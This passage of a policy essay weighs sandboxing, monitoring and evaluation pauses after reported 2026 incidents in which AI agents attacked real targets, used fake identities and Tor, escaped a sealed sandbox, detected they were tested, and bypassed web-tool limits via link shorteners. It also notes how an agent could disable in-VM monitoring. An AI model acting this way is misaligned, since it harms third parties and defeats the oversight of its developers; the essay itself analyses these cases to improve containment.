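Claude Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which companies use to monitor employees' computers. Companies therefore lose both the software's alerts about that activity and its ability to stop a program that behaves like malware.

Anthropic provides event logs instead, so administrators see an attack only when they next fetch the logs. If they do so once an hour and a theft takes ten minutes, they have only a one-in-six chance of fetching the logs during the theft. The logs may not help much afterwards either. Anthropic warns that when an agent follows hidden instructions to send data away, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

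Whether this loss matters more than the added protection depends on how good the monitoring was. In the laptop example, a process sandbox fails 0.5% of the time and a virtual machine 0.1%. If the company's EDR software works only with the process sandbox and stops half of the sandbox's failures before they do damage, the remaining risk is 0.25%, and the virtual machine is still safer. The sandbox becomes the safer choice only if the monitoring stops more than 80% of failures, which is hard to do because the software must distinguish an agent's unusual commands from a developer's.

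The company could isolate the agent and still monitor it. It could install monitoring inside the virtual machine, though an agent that gained control of the machine might disable the monitoring. It could also monitor what passes in and out of the machine. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through programs that enforce rules about files and the network, and these programs can inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it.

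As a precaution, a virtual machine is useful because its barrier works even when nobody notices an attack. METR's researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool Anthropic's monitoring. Isolation also conflicts less with monitoring for a laboratory, because the laboratory runs the software that passes commands from the model to the sandbox. It can record every command, and usually the model's written reasoning, however strong the sandbox is.

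### What sealed tests can miss

An agent on a sealed network might fail a task because it lacks a program that any attacker could download in seconds. Its low score would then look like a lack of skill. AISI had given its agents internet access to avoid this problem.

Testing a model under too much isolation can lower its score and lead a laboratory to isolate it too little later. Suppose a laboratory requires a virtual machine for any model that solves at least half of a set of 100 tasks. A new model would solve 60 with internet access but solves only 45 on a sealed network. If the laboratory runs only the sealed test, it will put the model in a weaker sandbox than its rule requires.

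The laboratory could estimate the size of this error with an older model that is too weak to do much harm online. If the old model solves 40 tasks with internet access and 30 without, isolation lowers its score by a quarter. Dividing the new model's score of 45 by 0.75 then gives 60, the correct score with internet access. Real corrections would be less exact, since a more capable model's score might fall by a smaller share because it can write its own tools, or by a larger share because it makes better use of what it finds online.

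An unrealistic environment can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity, despite measures to hide them. This is a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of skill, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. A sealed network is another clue, although many ordinary companies also restrict internet access.

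The precautionary reply is that realistic testing benefits the testers, while people who never agreed to take part bear much of the risk. Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking safeguards attacked real targets.

Simulations can recover some of the lost realism. AISI used them to find that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, without putting any real project at risk. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, so it is better at measuring known dangers than at revealing new ones. AISI was surprised when the agents used fake identities on a real code-hosting site, and a simulated site without simulated maintainers might never have revealed this behavior.

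### Restrictions on outside evaluators

Developers also isolate models from people who could check them. A company that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model risks leaking its trade secrets or even the model itself, so it limits what they can see and do, and how long they have.

Limits on evaluators' access to a model can hide dangerous abilities. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings, and white-box access lets them examine it fully and retrain it. Evaluators with no special access before release have to test the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may leave evaluators with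 too few results for a firm conclusion.

Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so a week has room for only three such runs in a row. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but if the first batch reveals a broken task, they have little time to fix it and start again.

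*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because of security fears and evaluators lack the information they need. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It matches six types of access with seven security risks, such as model theft and stolen credentials, so that a developer can add controls for a particular risk instead of refusing access. These controls include accounts that expire when the work ends and software that lets evaluators study a model's internals without being able to copy the model.

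Caution is reasonable here too, because evaluators often receive versions of a model without its usual safeguards. But the risks of a leak and an escape call for different restrictions. A developer can give evaluators deeper access to the model while requiring them to run it on a sealed network. This would often produce better evidence than testing a heavily restricted model on the open internet, and would put fewer outsiders at risk.

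Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A company that withdrew access, citing security, would lose that help, and so would its customers.

### Anthropic's August pause

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the incidents in Irregular's tests. It then stopped outside partners from running hacking tests on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. The pause on partners' tests lasted "several weeks", according to a Reuters report by Dey, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed.

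The main loss was several weeks of outside scrutiny when the findings could still have changed a model before its release. In return, Anthropic now has several layers of defence, where before it relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. It asks its partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor has to watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond the permitted targets.

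Some of the new rules impose almost no burden. Partners should check that a task is solvable, and should write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement that there is no access would give the model a reason to think that the systems it sees are fake.

Checking the connection before each run is a narrower measure that takes minutes and would probably have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's first search found about one harmful run in 23,500. At that rate, a partner doing 10,000 runs a month would expect 0.43 harmful runs a month. If the check caught 99% of open connections, that would fall to about 0.004 a month, so keeping the tests paused as well would prevent only that remainder.

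Anthropic didn't know the full extent of the problem on 30 July. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found the fourth incident only in August, and its wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had broken out of a supposedly sealed sandbox, an escape that a connection check alone might not have prevented. A broad pause was therefore a reasonable first response. Anthropic could probably have shortened the delay by readmitting partners one at a time, as each proved that its environment was closed.

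The company was more selective about training, pausing only the higher-risk environments in which unreleased models learn by trial and error while it built a classifier to block escape attempts there. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk environments still needed review or better monitoring. Since the rest of the training could continue, it is hard to call the pause over-containment.

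Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in response to more capable models, not the July incidents. It dates this effort to early April and says most teams had finished by early summer. Axios and Reuters both mention the move in their accounts of the pause, and Axios adds that product teams stopped developing new features, which can make the pause look more disruptive than it was.

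### AISI's two-month pause

AISI stopped the affected tests on 28 July and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. After working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations.

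The pause covered the weeks when OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so OpenAI made both decisions without results from AISI's most demanding tests. It had other evidence, including Irregular's tests, but a government body without a commercial interest would have been a useful check.

AISI also had a narrower option. It says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could perhaps have moved some hacking tests behind them within days and accepted lower scores for a while. But ordinary filters might not have been enough, because the agents had used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. AISI was also still auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. And it relies on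 companies' goodwill, which a second incident could have damaged more than a delay did.

A short halt followed by sealed tests would probably have been better than waiting two months for the full set of controls, but the new policy is a good compromise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. Staff can still grant it if they justify the decision, and AISI is building controls meant to keep the tests as realistic as they need to be. AISI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve Zero Energy, which suggests that stricter controls don't have to stop testers from discovering a major advance.

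### Anthropic's October suspension

Anthropic's August rules covered hacking tests. In October the company disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on ordinary websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

This step is harder to justify by the harm alone, which Anthropic considers minimal. Some of the cases also came from employees' everyday use of Claude, which a limit on evaluations doesn't affect. The company also loses its most realistic test of how Claude treats other people's websites. If it never tests a browsing agent on the live web, its customers will be the first to see how the agent behaves there.

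Blocking only the dangerous actions would be a narrower response. A filter that let Claude read pages but not submit forms would have stopped the false tip to the police, but it would be less reliable against the other cases. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and a badly written website can let a visitor run commands through an address that looks like a request to read a page. Saved copies of websites would be safer and enough for many tests of research or form-filling.

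The precautionary argument for the suspension is that Anthropic had found several kinds of workaround, some on government websites, and couldn't be sure it had found them all. Cutting off the web for a few weeks while engineers build better filters and copies of common sites is a small setback compared with having to apologize to public agencies again. This argument weakens the longer the suspension lasts. Once those tools are ready, Anthropic should reopen the web for tests that can't be run on saved copies, starting with sites whose owners have agreed to take part.
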